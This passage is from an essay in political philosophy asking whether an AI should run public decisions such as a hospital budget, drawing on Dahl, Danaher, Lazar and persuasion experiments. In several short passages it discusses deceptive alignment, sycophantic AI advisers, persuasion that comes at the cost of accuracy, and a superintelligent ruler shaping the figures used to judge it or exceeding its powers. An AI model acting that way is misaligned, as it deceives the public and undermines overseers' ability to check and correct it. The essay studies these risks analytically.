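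Kogelmann concludes that epistocracy cannot be implemented, but his argument supports a weaker claim. He admits that rule by people who are competent in every way except motivation might still be better than democracy, and that finding out would take more research. Counting the kinds of mistake each system allows isn't enough, because a system that allows fewer kinds could still do more harm, just as a car with two dangerous faults can cause more crashes than a car with five.

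His argument is about human voters, but part of it also applies to AI. If the ministry announced that the system with the best predictions of waiting times would write the hospital budget, companies would train their systems to predict waiting times. The ministry could then infer less from a high score about how a system handled anything else. Keeping the questions secret would help, and so would asking about future events, because nobody can look up those answers. But the ministry still couldn't tell from good predictions which ends an AI would pursue once it wrote the budget, just as an examiner can't tell a voter's motives from an exam.

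### When a persuasive adviser looks like a good one

Members of parliament may ignore the scores and instead read the AI's report, or question it for an hour, and decide that it obviously understands hospitals. This is a risky way to judge an adviser, because the AI may be persuasive without being right. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments in which AI systems and humans tried to persuade people in written conversations. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped to choose the topics and could earn cash prizes. The AI systems still shifted people's views on British policy questions by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did.

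The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. The AI still won by 4.1 points. Its advantage disappeared only when the researchers made it write messages as short as the debaters' and take as long to send them.

The AI seems to have won mainly because it said more. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without the limits and about 12 with them. Across the experiments, the number of claims a persuader made predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. When the AI had to be brief, people also rated its arguments about 12 points lower on a 100-point scale and felt they had learned less. A member of parliament who is impressed by the AI's arguments after a long conversation may partly be reacting to how many there were.

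Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found that where training and prompting methods made language models more persuasive, they also made them systematically less accurate. Their study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people and checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims.

A persuasive adviser may still be a good one. An adviser who knows a lot about hospitals will have a lot to say, and some of it will persuade people because it is true. These experiments also tested members of the public in short conversations, not ministers with staff who could check the claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But parliament may vote on the budget in the same week that it hears from the AI, before the effect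 has had time to fade.

Given these experiments, parliamentary clerks could cut the AI's and the analysts' recommendations to the same length, remove anything that shows who wrote which, and have someone independent check the facts before members read either one. Members would then be less likely to prefer an adviser just because it had more to say.

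## Objections that remain when the expert is a machine

Suppose the hospital AI passes every fair test its critics can design and really does judge hospital policy better than parliament, including how much a mother's longer drive matters. Some objections to epistocracy would then lose most of their force. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) separates instrumental objections, such as that expert rule would make inequality worse, from non-instrumental ones, such as that it would dominate people or impose values on them. Instrumental objections are about bad results, most of which a ruler with better judgment should avoid. Non-instrumental objections apply even when the results are good.

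But philosophers developed most of these objections with human experts in mind. An objection that depends on how power affects people, or on what it is like to be under another person's authority, may not apply to a machine.

### Is anyone wise and good enough to rule?

The political scientist Robert Dahl used the word "guardianship" for rule by a minority whose special knowledge and virtue supposedly qualify them to govern. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), he argued that guardians would have to know what is good for the community, know how to bring it about, and reliably want to do it. In Rost's summary of the argument, these demands are practically impossible to meet, and no identifiable group has ever shown the necessary competence.

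This is largely a claim about human beings, and a machine could one day be an exception. AI systems already forecast well enough that the required knowledge of means looks achievable. Knowledge of ends is harder to establish, but the assumption here is that the AI has that too.

Virtue is more complicated. The AI has no relatives to favor and no election to win, so some familiar temptations don't affect it. But people have long experience of what ambition and greed look like in other people, and much less experience of how an AI's aims go wrong. Rost mentions the possibility of "deceptive alignment", in which a model appears to share its makers' aims during testing but pursues different ones in use. In that case, good test results would be poor evidence of virtue.

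Rost concludes that if an AI had the knowledge Dahl thought unattainable, the case against guardianship would have to rest on its deeper arguments alone. One of Dahl's deeper arguments was that democracy is a gamble. A people that acts for itself may learn to act rightly, and it can't learn this if guardians make its decisions.

*Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) similarly argues that people don't develop civic virtue by delegating politics to AI agents that represent them as individual voters. It adds that arguments between human opponents bring out information that would otherwise stay hidden. For example, a campaign to save the maternity unit might reveal that ambulances can't use the mountain road in January. A good enough AI could perhaps find this out by asking the ambulance drivers, but it couldn't give members of parliament the experience of closing the wrong unit and having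 to answer for it.

### Does an AI ruler make anyone a social inferior?

Someone could have complete confidence in a panel of experts and still resent having them above her. The philosopher Niko Kolodny builds much of his defence of democracy on this kind of complaint. He thinks people have a claim not to stand beneath another person in a social hierarchy, and that unequal power is one source of such hierarchy. If everyone has an equal say in political decisions, the state can give people orders without making them inferior to any other citizen.

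Being subject to a thing is different from being subject to a person. A farmer plans her whole year around the weather, but she isn't its inferior. If the hospital AI is more like the weather than like a duke, people in the rural district do not gain a superior when it closes their unit. No citizen has any say over the budget, so none has more say than another.

Unlike the weather, the AI has an owner. The engineers who decide how much a long drive counts have power over the district, which has no similar power over them. So does a company that can change the system overnight, even if it never does. Qureshi, in a podcast summary, describes three developments that could together shift power to a small group of AI leaders or state actors. People could lose their economic power, disruption to what they know could stop them from noticing, and a few people could then seize power more easily. Qureshi's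 concern is about whole societies, but the hospital budget has the same weakness on a smaller scale, because whoever controls the AI becomes the district's superior, even though the AI itself is not.

Parliament could reduce this problem by owning the system, setting its priorities in open debate, and banning any change to them without a vote. The engineers would then be more like the clerks who print an act of parliament. But citizens would then decide how to weigh the ends through their representatives, and the AI would only work out the means, which is a smaller role than its most enthusiastic supporters want for it.

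In Thomas Christiano's version of the equality objection, people must be able to see that they are being treated as equals. People disagree about justice and tend to judge it from their own position in life, so a ruler's honest attempt to be fair can look like favouritism to those who lose. Christiano thinks people can recognise an equal vote as equal treatment despite these disagreements. An AI might give every patient's interests the same weight, but a closure notice wouldn't show the midwife that it had. Rost suspects that the subjects of a vastly more capable ruler might be unable to tell whether it treated them as equals, even if it did.

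This difficulty is smaller for the hospital AI, because open testing could show the midwife that it doesn't favour cities. But her judgment would still count for nothing, whereas in a referendum she would at least have one vote. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* argues that deference to a superintelligent judge would undermine self-respect, because people respect themselves partly as independent sources of claims that others should take seriously. Noema's *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI* warns against surrendering collective judgment to systems that cannot acknowledge human dignity. The AI could record the midwife's opinion as a fact about what midwives want, but she meant it as a reason to keep the unit open.

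The claim that an AI can't be anyone's superior also depends on the AI not being a person. *Artificial Persons* (2026) examines John Rawls's view that persons have a sense of justice, which is the capacity to understand principles of justice and act from them. It argues that Rawls cared mainly about whether this disposition is reliable, rather than what it feels like to have it. On that reading, an AI might have a sense of justice without being conscious. This wouldn't be enough to make it a person, since Rawls also requires the capacity for a conception of one's own good.

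But comparing the AI to the weather leaves its supporters in an awkward position. To persuade people that the AI weighs ends well, they will want to describe it as deeply committed to justice and able to reflect on its values. The more accurate that description is, the more the AI resembles a wise person with power over everyone else, and the weaker the comparison becomes.

### Can a kind ruler make people unfree?

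The republican political theorist Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination. His best-known example is a slave with a kind master. The master lets him do as he likes but could change his mind at any time, and Pettit thinks this is enough to make the slave unfree. Rost points out that, by the same standard, citizens would be unfree under even a perfectly benevolent superintelligent governor if they had no effective way to contest what it does.

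One might answer, as Pettit does, that only an agent can dominate. A landslide that blocks a road makes life harder for the people beyond it, but it doesn't dominate them. If the hospital AI is just an elaborate formula, it doesn't dominate anyone either. But the government that enforces the formula is an agent. The police who clear the maternity unit work for a minister, and getting her instructions from a computer doesn't make her power over the protesters any less arbitrary.

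Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reject Pettit's account of freedom. They argue that your freedom depends on how likely other people are to interfere with you, rather than on whether they could. This disagreement matters more for an AI than for a king, because engineers might one day show that a particular system would never abuse its power. On Carter and Kramer's view, people would then have little to fear from it, but a follower of Pettit would still object that they were living by someone else's permission. In any case, the mothers are complaining about something the AI has already done, which is to close their unit.

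Whether the AI dominates them depends mainly on what they can do next. If they can take the decision to an independent tribunal, present evidence about the mountain road, and campaign for parliament to repeal the AI's powers, it probably dominates them no more than an ordinary ministry would. If they can do none of this, its good intentions don't prevent domination. Pettit's objection doesn't depend on the ruler being human, so it still applies wherever people cannot contest the AI's decisions.

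### Danaher and the threat of algocracy

A tribunal can do little to review a decision that nobody can explain. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), John Danaher argues that this problem could undermine the legitimacy of government, using "legitimacy" broadly enough to include authority. He calls a system an algocracy when algorithms organise the information behind decisions in ways that structure and limit what people can do within it. Such a system can exist without a machine takeover, and officials may still sign every decision.

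Danaher distinguishes two complaints about such systems. One is that they collect people's data secretly, which is a matter of privacy. The other, which interests him more, is that their reasoning is opaque, or inaccessible to human understanding. He models his argument on Estlund's warning that anyone who judges governments only by results may end up having to accept rule by an elite. People who are impressed by an algorithm's results may similarly come to accept decisions they can't understand. His argument has two premises:

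1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to participate in them and to comprehend them.
2. Increasing reliance on algocratic systems limits how far people can do either.
3. Therefore, reliance on such systems threatens the legitimacy of decision-making.

Danaher's main illustration is an Amazon warehouse. A traditional warehouse stores similar goods together. Amazon's "chaotic storage" system puts each new item wherever there is space and records its barcode. This wastes less room, but a worker can't find anything unless the computer plans her route. She knows what the system is for but can't follow how it works. Danaher fears that governments will gradually put the public in the same position, starting with simple systems and adding more complicated ones.

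Danaher thinks that a government that respects people as equals must let them scrutinise and challenge the factors behind its decisions. For him, knowing a system's purpose isn't enough, so if tax inspectors use an algorithm, people need to know more than that it picks out likely tax evaders. He doesn't ask that they understand every detail, but even a moderate understanding is hard to provide. Companies and governments keep many systems secret, machine learning produces rules that programmers often can't explain, and each new program depends on many older ones.

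He also considers whether the real rulers are the people who design the algorithms. This does not reassure him, because it would only turn the threat of algocracy back into the threat of epistocracy. The designers may not understand their own systems either.

Danaher thinks societies have to weigh the benefits of using algorithms in government against the loss of understanding, but he doesn't conclude that governments should get rid of algorithms. Tax agencies are often short of staff, and software can find patterns of evasion that inspectors miss. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky argues that automation can also protect minorities from officials' unconscious bias, though Danaher notes that designers may build the same bias into the software. He is pessimistic about finding a way to keep both the benefits and the understanding.

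Danaher's first premise is probably too strong. In most common-law countries, jurors deliberate in secret and give no reasons for their verdict. A convicted man can't find out which witness they believed, yet few people think this alone makes his imprisonment illegitimate. Estlund even uses the jury as his model of legitimate authority. Danaher could reply that the trial takes place in public, that both sides can challenge the evidence, and that ordinary citizens make the decision. That is a good reply, but it means other safeguards can partly make up for hidden reasoning. The ministry could provide some of them for the AI by publishing its data and holding a public hearing before each closure.

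### Chomanski on Queen Oona and her sage

In *Legitimacy and automated decisions*, Chomanski (2022) also weakens Danaher's first premise. He suggests that a lack of comprehension and informed participation is only a prima facie reason to think a decision less legitimate. On this view, legitimacy comes in degrees, and a government that uses an opaque system must justify using it.

Chomanski first shows how demanding that could be. He imagines a city council that must consult the public before changing a law, and holds the meeting at a place people can reach only by helicopter. Anyone may attend, but few can afford to. Similarly, an algorithm that takes years of technical training to understand is open to everyone only in theory. If it decides who gets poverty relief, the people it affects most are among the least able to pay for the training. Chomanski argues that a simple explanation, such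 as "you would have got the loan if you earned twice as much", would not solve the problem, because people would still need technical skill to check that it was accurate.

Chomanski then imagines Queen Oona, who judges criminal cases and is harsher when she is hungry or her favourite polo team has lost. A sage starts advising her without ever explaining herself, and independent auditors find that Oona's verdicts become more accurate. Chomanski thinks this is clearly an improvement, and he considers two ways the story could continue. In one, Oona develops a skill at judging cases that she can't put into words. In the other, she learns that the sage is more accurate alone and defers to her whenever they disagree. Oona becomes equally accurate either way, and she can't always give reasons in either case. Chomanski argues that since we would welcome her new skill, we should welcome her deference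 too.

Real judges may be less transparent than they seem. Chomanski cites Jane Goodman-Delahunty and Siegfried Ludwig Sporer's review of research on judicial decisions. In one study it covers, judges said they considered many factors when setting bail, including the defendant's ties to the community. The researchers found that the judges had mostly just followed the prosecutor's recommendation. It is unfair to compare an opaque machine with an ideal judge who knows and reports her own reasons.

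But a stated reason can be useful even if it isn't the real one. If a judge refuses bail because a man has no ties to the town, his lawyer can call his landlord and his employer as witnesses. A risk score with no explanation gives the lawyer nothing to answer. Chomanski's comparison of real people with real machines therefore understates what people lose when decisions come without reasons. A government could avoid some of this loss by requiring a written justification for each AI recommendation.

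The Oona story is also about guilt, which is a question of fact, so auditors could in principle find out how often she was right. The story therefore supports deferring to the hospital AI's forecasts much more strongly than to its priorities.

Chomanski resolves the tension between his two arguments by observing that most voters don't understand how governments make decisions now. They may have little to lose from algocracy, so he recommends asking whether it improves outcomes. But public scrutiny can protect people who take no part in it. A voter who has never opened a budget benefits when a journalist or opposition member reads it closely, and she loses this protection if decisions are made by an algorithm that nobody can read.

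### Who owes the public an explanation?

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that opacity makes a government illegitimate only because it leads to violations of duties to the public and of the public's rights. Algorithmic decision-makers, however, don't seem to be subject to these constraints in the relevant sense. Volkov infers that the usual standards of legitimacy don't apply to them with quite the same force, and that anyone who thinks rule by algorithm is illegitimate needs a reason other than opacity.

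His diagnosis helps explain why opacity sometimes seems harmless. Most people can't explain how a weather model works, but they have no complaint about that because nobody owed them an explanation. A minister who closes a hospital ward and hides her reasons has failed to give the public an explanation she owed them. If an AI closes the ward without explanation, it may not be violating a duty, because it may not have any duties.

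Even if an AI has no duties to violate, other people may still have violated theirs. A landlord who has to keep his building warm still has that duty after he installs a thermostat, even though the thermostat has none. Likewise, when parliament gives the AI control of the hospital budget, parliament still owes the mothers an explanation for what happens to their unit, even if the AI holds power by law, since parliament passed that law and can repeal it. As long as some person or institution controls the AI, Danaher's objection can be directed at them.

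Volkov's point would matter most if people no longer controlled the AI. The mothers would then have no one to complain to except a ruler that owed them nothing. That looks more like the new objection Volkov asks for than an excuse for the ruler. A government might wrong people by subjecting them to a power that can't owe them an explanation.

### When the checks on power fail together

Rost distinguishes opaque reasoning from incomprehensible reasoning, a distinction that Danaher's argument requires. Reasoning is opaque when people lack the access or tools to read it. It is incomprehensible when even someone with full access couldn't follow it, because it depends on mental operations that humans can't perform. Engineers and lawmakers may be able to fix opacity. Rost thinks only incomprehensibility would make a ruler illegitimate no matter what engineers and lawmakers did.

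His example of mere opacity is COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate whether an offender will commit another crime. It was a simple statistical model, but defendants couldn't examine it because the developer claimed it as a trade secret. In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to use it with restrictions, including written warnings about its limitations. A 200-page judgment may also be hard to read, but a diligent enough reader can follow it because the judge's mind works much like her own.

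Rost expects a superintelligent ruler to be incomprehensible, because its advantage over people would come from thinking in ways they can't. If it had to reason only in ways people could follow, it would lose that advantage. But people could still assess some of its decisions, since a good answer can be much easier to check than to find. A crossword clue may take an hour to solve and a few seconds to confirm. An AI might find a better hospital budget by a method nobody understands, then defend it with figures and arguments that a parliamentary committee can assess. Such checking works best where people already agree on what counts as a good answer.

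Rost's more original argument is about how checks on power depend on one another. He asks whether a proposed AI ruler would be legitimate, accountable, open to correction or shutdown, free of domination, limited in scope, and resilient. In ordinary institutions, a weakness in one of these areas need not undermine the others. A central bank may explain itself badly, but legislators can still question its governor and eventually replace her.

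Legitimacy, accountability and freedom from domination all require people to judge the ruler's decisions for themselves. Citizens have to understand its reasons, overseers have to assess its performance, and those who object have to be able to make a case. If the ruler's judgment is so far beyond theirs that nobody can do any of this, all three protections fail together. Suppose, for example, that each of three checks misses one bad budget in ten. If they work independently, all three will miss the same bad budget only once in a thousand. If they all rely on the same overseers, and those overseers don't understand the budgets well enough to judge them, all three could miss one bad budget in ten.

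People couldn't judge whether the ruler was doing well from results alone either. Someone would have to choose measures of success and notice when those measures stopped tracking what people care about. Rost points out that a superintelligent ruler might be the only one able to tell when this happened. It could also anticipate and shape the figures people used to judge it.

Rost doubts that a legal limit on the AI's powers would hold for long. Legislatures might give it new policy areas because it had handled the old ones well. In an emergency, it might exceed its powers and receive approval afterwards because the intervention worked. Policy areas also overlap, so control of a hospital budget leads to decisions about roads for ambulances and housing for nurses. Rost thinks that better institutions might contain this growth, but that incomprehensible reasoning and permanent domination would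 need new political theory.

Critics could say that Rost reaches this result by testing AI rulers against democratic ideals. He answers that existing institutions get mixed results on his tests, so the tests aren't rigged to fail everything. That shows the tests can distinguish between human institutions, but not that they are the right tests. An instrumentalist would reject at least the demand that citizens be able to follow the ruler's reasoning, but would still have to explain how anyone could know that the outcomes were just.

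The hospital AI is far from superintelligent, so none of these failures is inevitable. The ministry's analysts can still examine its work. Parliament could keep its checks independent by paying for a second group of analysts who use different data and don't rely on the AI. This would cost money every year and would look wasteful while the AI was doing well.

### A people with nothing to its credit

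Donahue uses AI rule to find out what is wrong with epistocracy itself. Human experts bring human faults, so an objection to rule by economists may really be an objection to economists. His argument can be set out in steps:

1. In an AI epistocracy, the ruler by definition judges better than any person or group of people.
2. The most popular objections to epistocracy don't apply to this kind of rule.
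3. A fundamental objection to epistocracy has to apply to all its forms, including this one.
4. No form of epistocracy gives a people adequate opportunity to develop a record of meaningful moral achievement.
5. Therefore epistocracy is fundamentally flawed, however good the ruler's decisions are.

The definition in the first step makes the second easier to accept. Landemore's argument that large and varied groups can outthink experts has no force against an AI that, by definition, outthinks the groups as well. Invidious comparisons between citizens mostly disappear too, and it would be odd to accuse the AI of favouring its own social class. But domination and the power of the AI's owners remain. Even if Donahue has found a fundamental objection, it is not the only one that applies to machines.

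He calls it the Collective Moral Achievement Objection, and it concerns what a people does together rather than what individuals do. The British Parliament abolished the slave trade in 1807, after two decades of campaigning in which hundreds of thousands of people signed petitions. Britons can count this as something their country eventually got right, after doing terrible wrong. If a wise machine had ruled Britain and banned the trade in 1787, they could take much less credit.

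In the same example, a ban in 1787 might have spared hundreds of thousands of Africans the Atlantic crossing. Collective achievement may be valuable, but not so valuable that any of them should have had to suffer the crossing so that the British could improve themselves.

Choosing a good AI would be some achievement for a people, since it would take judgment and some courage. Parliament would have to test several systems, check how they treat rural districts, and resist lobbying by the companies selling them. But a town that commissions a great architect deserves credit for picking her and paying the bill, much less for the building, and little more for her later work there. Keeping a good AI would likewise add little to the people's achievement in choosing it. People born after the choice could claim even less, since they would only have inherited the AI.

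Keeping the AI could be a continuing achievement if citizens reviewed its budgets every year and were ready to replace it. But to review its priorities, they would need a considered view of what the country owes to mothers in remote districts. They would then be doing much of the moral reasoning themselves, and the arrangement would be closer to democracy with a very good adviser. If they kept the AI only because nobody had complained, there would be little to admire. So a people can achieve something by keeping a good AI, but the achievement is greater when they decide more for themselves.

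Defenders of AI rule could reply that voters already leave most decisions to their representatives, so if a country can take credit for what its parliament does, perhaps it can take credit for what its AI does. But members of parliament belong to the people they represent, and the arguments that change their minds usually begin among the public. When a national football team wins under a foreign coach, the victory still belongs to the country because its own players were on the pitch, but in a country ruled entirely by AI, none of its people would take part in governing.

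Donahue's objection therefore survives the test, but it only gives a country a reason not to hand over power. It does not show that the AI would lack authority or that the police could not enforce its decisions. The objection is strong against proposals to let AI make most high-stakes decisions. It is much weaker against giving an AI control of one hospital budget, because the country would still be free to do well or badly on schools, refugees and war.

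In the table below, an objection is "answered" if it fails against an AI ruler, "weakened" if it now depends on the particular system or how people use it, and "standing" if it applies to a machine as much as to a human expert.

| Objection | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No group has the knowledge and virtue to rule | Weakened | An AI might have the knowledge, but tests may not reveal its aims |
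| Expert rule ranks some citizens above others | Weakened | The AI isn't a citizen, but its priorities may be those of the people who made it |
| The ruler becomes everyone's social superior | Answered | This holds only while the AI is not a person |
| The people who control the ruler become the superiors | Standing | Owners and engineers can change what the AI does |
| People can't see that the ruler treats them as equals | Weakened | Open testing can show equal treatment, though people's own judgment still counts for nothing |
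| A benevolent ruler whom nobody can contest makes people unfree | Standing | Good intentions don't give people a way to challenge a decision |
| People can't read the ruler's reasoning | Weakened | Better tools, published data and public hearings can help, and human reasons are often hidden too |
| No human could follow the ruler's reasoning | Standing | People could check some answers, but not whether the ruler had weighed ends well |
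| Several checks on power fail together | Standing | Independent analysts can prevent this only while they can still assess the AI's work |
| A people loses its chance of collective moral achievement | Standing | Choosing a good AI is a smaller achievement than governing well, though other benefits may outweigh the loss |

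## Who rules when officials always follow the AI's advice

A supporter of the hospital resolution can dismiss most of these objections by denying that the AI rules anybody. Parliament votes on every budget and approved the closure of the maternity unit, and the police take orders from a minister. If the AI is only an adviser, it doesn't need a right to rule, and the expert/boss objection doesn't seem to apply.

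### Parliament's authority and the AI's choices

The supporter can add that the mothers' duty to accept the closure comes from parliament's vote. A law's authority doesn't depend on who thought of it, and members often pass bills that civil servants drafted or lobbyists suggested. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) argues similarly that employees may trust a system's advice without accepting its right to decide for them, and that an employer's rules can give weight to a system's output without giving the system a manager's authority. If a hospital tells its nurses to follow a computer-generated rota, the nurses who follow it are obeying the hospital.

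Engel (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describes how German constitutional law traces state power back to the voters. Any interference with freedom or property must be based on a statute, and the official who carries it out must owe her post to a government that parliament put in office. An official who always follows the AI's advice can still meet both requirements.

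The opposite answer is that an official's signature means little if the official signs without thinking. A six-year-old king may sign every law, but historians will say that his regent ruled the country. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that formal authority doesn't fully describe practical influence, because a system can influence whoever holds the right to decide.

Both answers can be true, because one concerns where the duty to obey comes from and the other who chooses what the law requires. But this distinction doesn't fully defend the supporter's position, since parliament's authority may depend on its members using their judgment. Suppose twelve jurors agree before a trial to return whatever verdict a brilliant detective recommends. They hear the evidence, she passes them a note, and all twelve vote as she recommends. The court has followed every formal step, but the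 defendant could fairly complain that he never had a jury trial.

On Estlund's theory, democratic decisions bind people because discussion and voting tend to produce good ones. If members no longer discuss hospital budgets, the budgets are only as good as the AI makes them, and the supporter has to claim that the AI knows better. The expert/boss objection therefore does apply when officials always follow the AI's advice, to the extent that they have stopped judging what they sign.

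### Why the rate of agreement can't settle it

Suppose a health minister has approved all 100 of the AI's recommendations. She may have studied each one and found it sound, or read none of them. The AI may also have learned what she likes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that AI advisers could be sycophantic, biased towards confirming what their users already believe. In that case, the agreement would partly reflect the minister's influence over the AI.

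If the AI makes mistakes that a careful minister would catch, a record of approving every recommendation is some evidence that she isn't checking them. Suppose one recommendation in 50 is bad enough to refuse. A minister who catches every bad one has a chance of 0.98 to the power of 100, or about 13 per cent, of approving 100 in a row. A minister who reads nothing will always approve all 100, so a perfect record would be suspicious. But if only one recommendation in 500 is that bad, a careful minister will approve 100 in a row about 82 per cent of the time. As the AI improves, her record becomes weaker evidence of whether she is still paying attention.

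Refusals don't prove that a minister is using her judgment either. If she worried about looking like a rubber stamp, she could refuse every tenth recommendation, or refuse whatever upset her donors. A law requiring a minimum number of refusals wouldn't solve this, because she could meet the minimum in the same ways.

### Four better tests

Four questions reveal more than the agreement rate does:

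1. Would the officials have refused a recommendation if they had found it wrong?
2. Can they state the reasons for their decision?
3. Can they end the arrangement?
4. Can voters punish them for it?

A minister may sincerely say she would refuse any recommendation she found to be wrong, yet never find one because she never looks. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, reviewers need adequate information, competence, time and a practical ability to refuse. Time is the easiest of these to check. A committee with ten hours to consider 400 recommendations has 90 seconds for each.

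Auditors could check the rest by slipping in a few recommendations with serious mistakes and withdrawing them before they took effect. Airports similarly test security staff by adding images of weapons to X-rays of ordinary bags. If the committee approves a plan to send stroke patients to a hospital without a scanner, it probably isn't reading the recommendations properly.

Officials don't have to redo the AI's work to pass this test. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, asks how people should respond to an AI that is more reliable than they are. One view, which he calls AI preemptionism, is that they should replace their own reasons with its verdict, much as Raz thinks an authority's directive replaces a person's own judgment. Lange prefers to treat the verdict as a strong reason to weigh with others. He thinks people should normally defer, but should hold back in any of these situations:

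- The question lies outside the area in which the AI has proved reliable.
- There is evidence that the AI is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
- They have evidence that the AI probably didn't consider.

Lange's conditions concern belief, not political power, but they also describe a minister who follows nearly all the advice she gets and still judges it. If a midwife told her that ambulances can't use the mountain road in January, she would delay the closure until someone had checked whether the AI knew this. That may be hard to do. Lange warns that people who have seen an AI succeed may assume it has already considered whatever they know.

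The power to end the arrangement has to be usable. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026) observes that a delegation can last after people have stopped authorising it, and that any description of an institution should include how hard it is to revoke. Some of the difficulty is political. Slater imagines an AI called Landru, whose policies people generally agree are far better than the politicians' own. The politicians begin to adopt Landru's policies instead of developing their own. Eventually one politician goes against Landru's advice and the results are bad. The outraged citizens vote in a referendum to follow Landru automatically.

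Slater invented this story, but real politicians would face similar pressure. Suppose a minister overrules the AI only when she has strong evidence against it, and she is right in 70 out of 100 cases. The public will blame her for the other 30. A minister who followed the AI in the same 100 cases would be wrong in 70, but he could blame the AI for all of them. Officials may therefore keep the power to overrule the AI but find it too risky to use.

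Voters can correct this only if they punish ministers for following bad advice as well as for ignoring good advice, and if they have somebody else to vote for. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that democratic authorisation can make automated decision systems legitimate because it gives people equal influence, whether or not it improves the results. But if every party promises to enact the AI's budget, a voter who objects to the closure can't change the budget by voting for a different party, so voters have equal but very little influence over hospitals.

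An arrangement can pass some of these tests and fail others. Suppose members of parliament never read the budgets but examine the AI's record every year and could easily replace it. Because they still judge the AI, this may be a respectable way to govern, but they are delegating the decision and should not pretend that the AI only advises them. If they judge neither the budgets nor the AI, and can't realistically stop following it, then the AI rules the hospitals, even though parliament keeps the legal authority.

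### Blind deference and conditional authorisation

In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the political philosopher Cristina Lafont opposes arrangements of this kind, which expect citizens to defer blindly, that is, to accept political decisions they cannot control. Ordinary representation isn't blind in this sense, because citizens can question, pressure and replace their representatives. Blind deference might produce good laws, but citizens could not see those laws as their own. Lafont also doubts that it is a shortcut to better policy, because many policies succeed only if citizens are willing to go along with them.

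Under the hospital resolution, citizens defer to parliament, which defers to the AI. Citizens can vote out their members of parliament, but if those members have no real control over the AI, this power doesn't give citizens any control over the hospitals.

Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in the working paper *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (also known as *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will*), hold that legitimacy rests on forms of conditional authorisation, such as elections, among rough equals. They therefore worry that nobody would seem qualified to resist a superintelligent adviser, so people's authorisation of it would become unconditional in practice, even if the law didn't change.

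Voters could still dismiss the adviser if hospitals plainly got worse, but the argument is stronger when people disagree about what counts as worse. Suppose deaths decline under the AI's budgets, but a third of the country thinks the budgets are unfair to rural districts. The AI defends the budgets with more and better arguments than its critics have. Anyone who wants to dismiss it must ask voters to trust their own sense of fairness over an adviser that most of them consider wiser than themselves.

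One remedy is to let the authorisation expire. If the resolution lapsed every two years, its opponents wouldn't have to prove that the AI had failed, because its supporters would have to win a new vote. Slater also thinks authorisation must be regular. He compares the public to an employer who has allowed an assistant to make important decisions for him. The assistant doesn't wrong him by making them, but the employer still hasn't made them himself. For Slater, a people governs itself only if it makes enough of its important decisions over a long period, so a single vote isn't enough.

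He adds that the public must be informed, because people can't be responsible for a policy if they know nothing about it or the reasons for it. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes similar safeguards for the rules that govern AI, including scheduled amendments, published reasons for trade-offs between values, and a right to petition for changes and receive a response.

### Is "the AI recommended it" an explanation?

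Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, gives a fuller account of why officials owe the public reasons. He defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they can't do the same in return. He denies that competence alone gives anyone a right to it. In his view, even people who use power for good ends must follow proper procedures (which he calls legitimacy) and have the political community's authorisation (which he calls authority). Estlund uses both words differently.

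He then argues for a publicity requirement, under which reasonably competent citizens must be able to find out whether those who govern them meet both standards. In his example, a town decides to appoint 100 litter constables. A computer selects them at random, notifies only them, and keeps no record. The next day, one of them orders you to pick up litter you didn't drop. He can't prove he is a constable, and you can't check. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constable any authority over you.

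Officials can meet the publicity requirement only if they can explain their decisions. Lazar thinks they owe these explanations mainly to the whole political community, because it gave officials their authority. The minister therefore owes an explanation to stroke patients in the cities as well as to mothers in the rural district. She or her officials should be able to say which rules and evidence the AI used, whether it treated similar districts alike, whether a small change in the data would have reversed the result, and who was responsible for the decision. She doesn't have to describe the AI's inner workings.

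If the minister says "The AI recommended it", she answers almost none of these questions. That may be why she signed, but people want to know why the unit should close. She could add that the AI is right more often than her analysts, which is a reason to trust the recommendation but doesn't explain what is wrong with keeping the unit open.

Lazar imagines someone who bases every decision on a horoscope and, by chance, does very well. He thinks this person is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. The comparison is a little unfair because the hospital AI's success is not due to chance. But even if horoscopes were reliable, people who followed them wouldn't know the reasons for their choices, and the same is true of a country that follows an AI without knowing its reasons.

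One objection is that most patients would prefer a treatment that works to one that doctors can explain. Lazar replies that medicine has advantages that governments often lack. Trials can show whether a treatment works, patients have good reason to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients both want the patient to get better. Where a government has similar advantages, "the AI recommended it" may be enough of an explanation. If an AI predicts a bad flu season and the minister orders extra beds, the public can check the prediction in spring, and hardly anyone has a reason to want it to be wrong. But no trial could show that better stroke care was worth a longer drive for the mothers.

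A minister could also ask the AI to write her explanation. Revel and Pénigaud point out that language models are excellent at producing plausible reasons for whatever people ask about, which makes their explanations of their own choices unreliable. The AI could probably have written an equally good speech for keeping the unit open. Opposition members should therefore ask her something the speech doesn't cover, such as what evidence would have changed her mind. If she can give a sensible answer without consulting the AI, she has probably judged its recommendation for herself.

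### What central banks do differently

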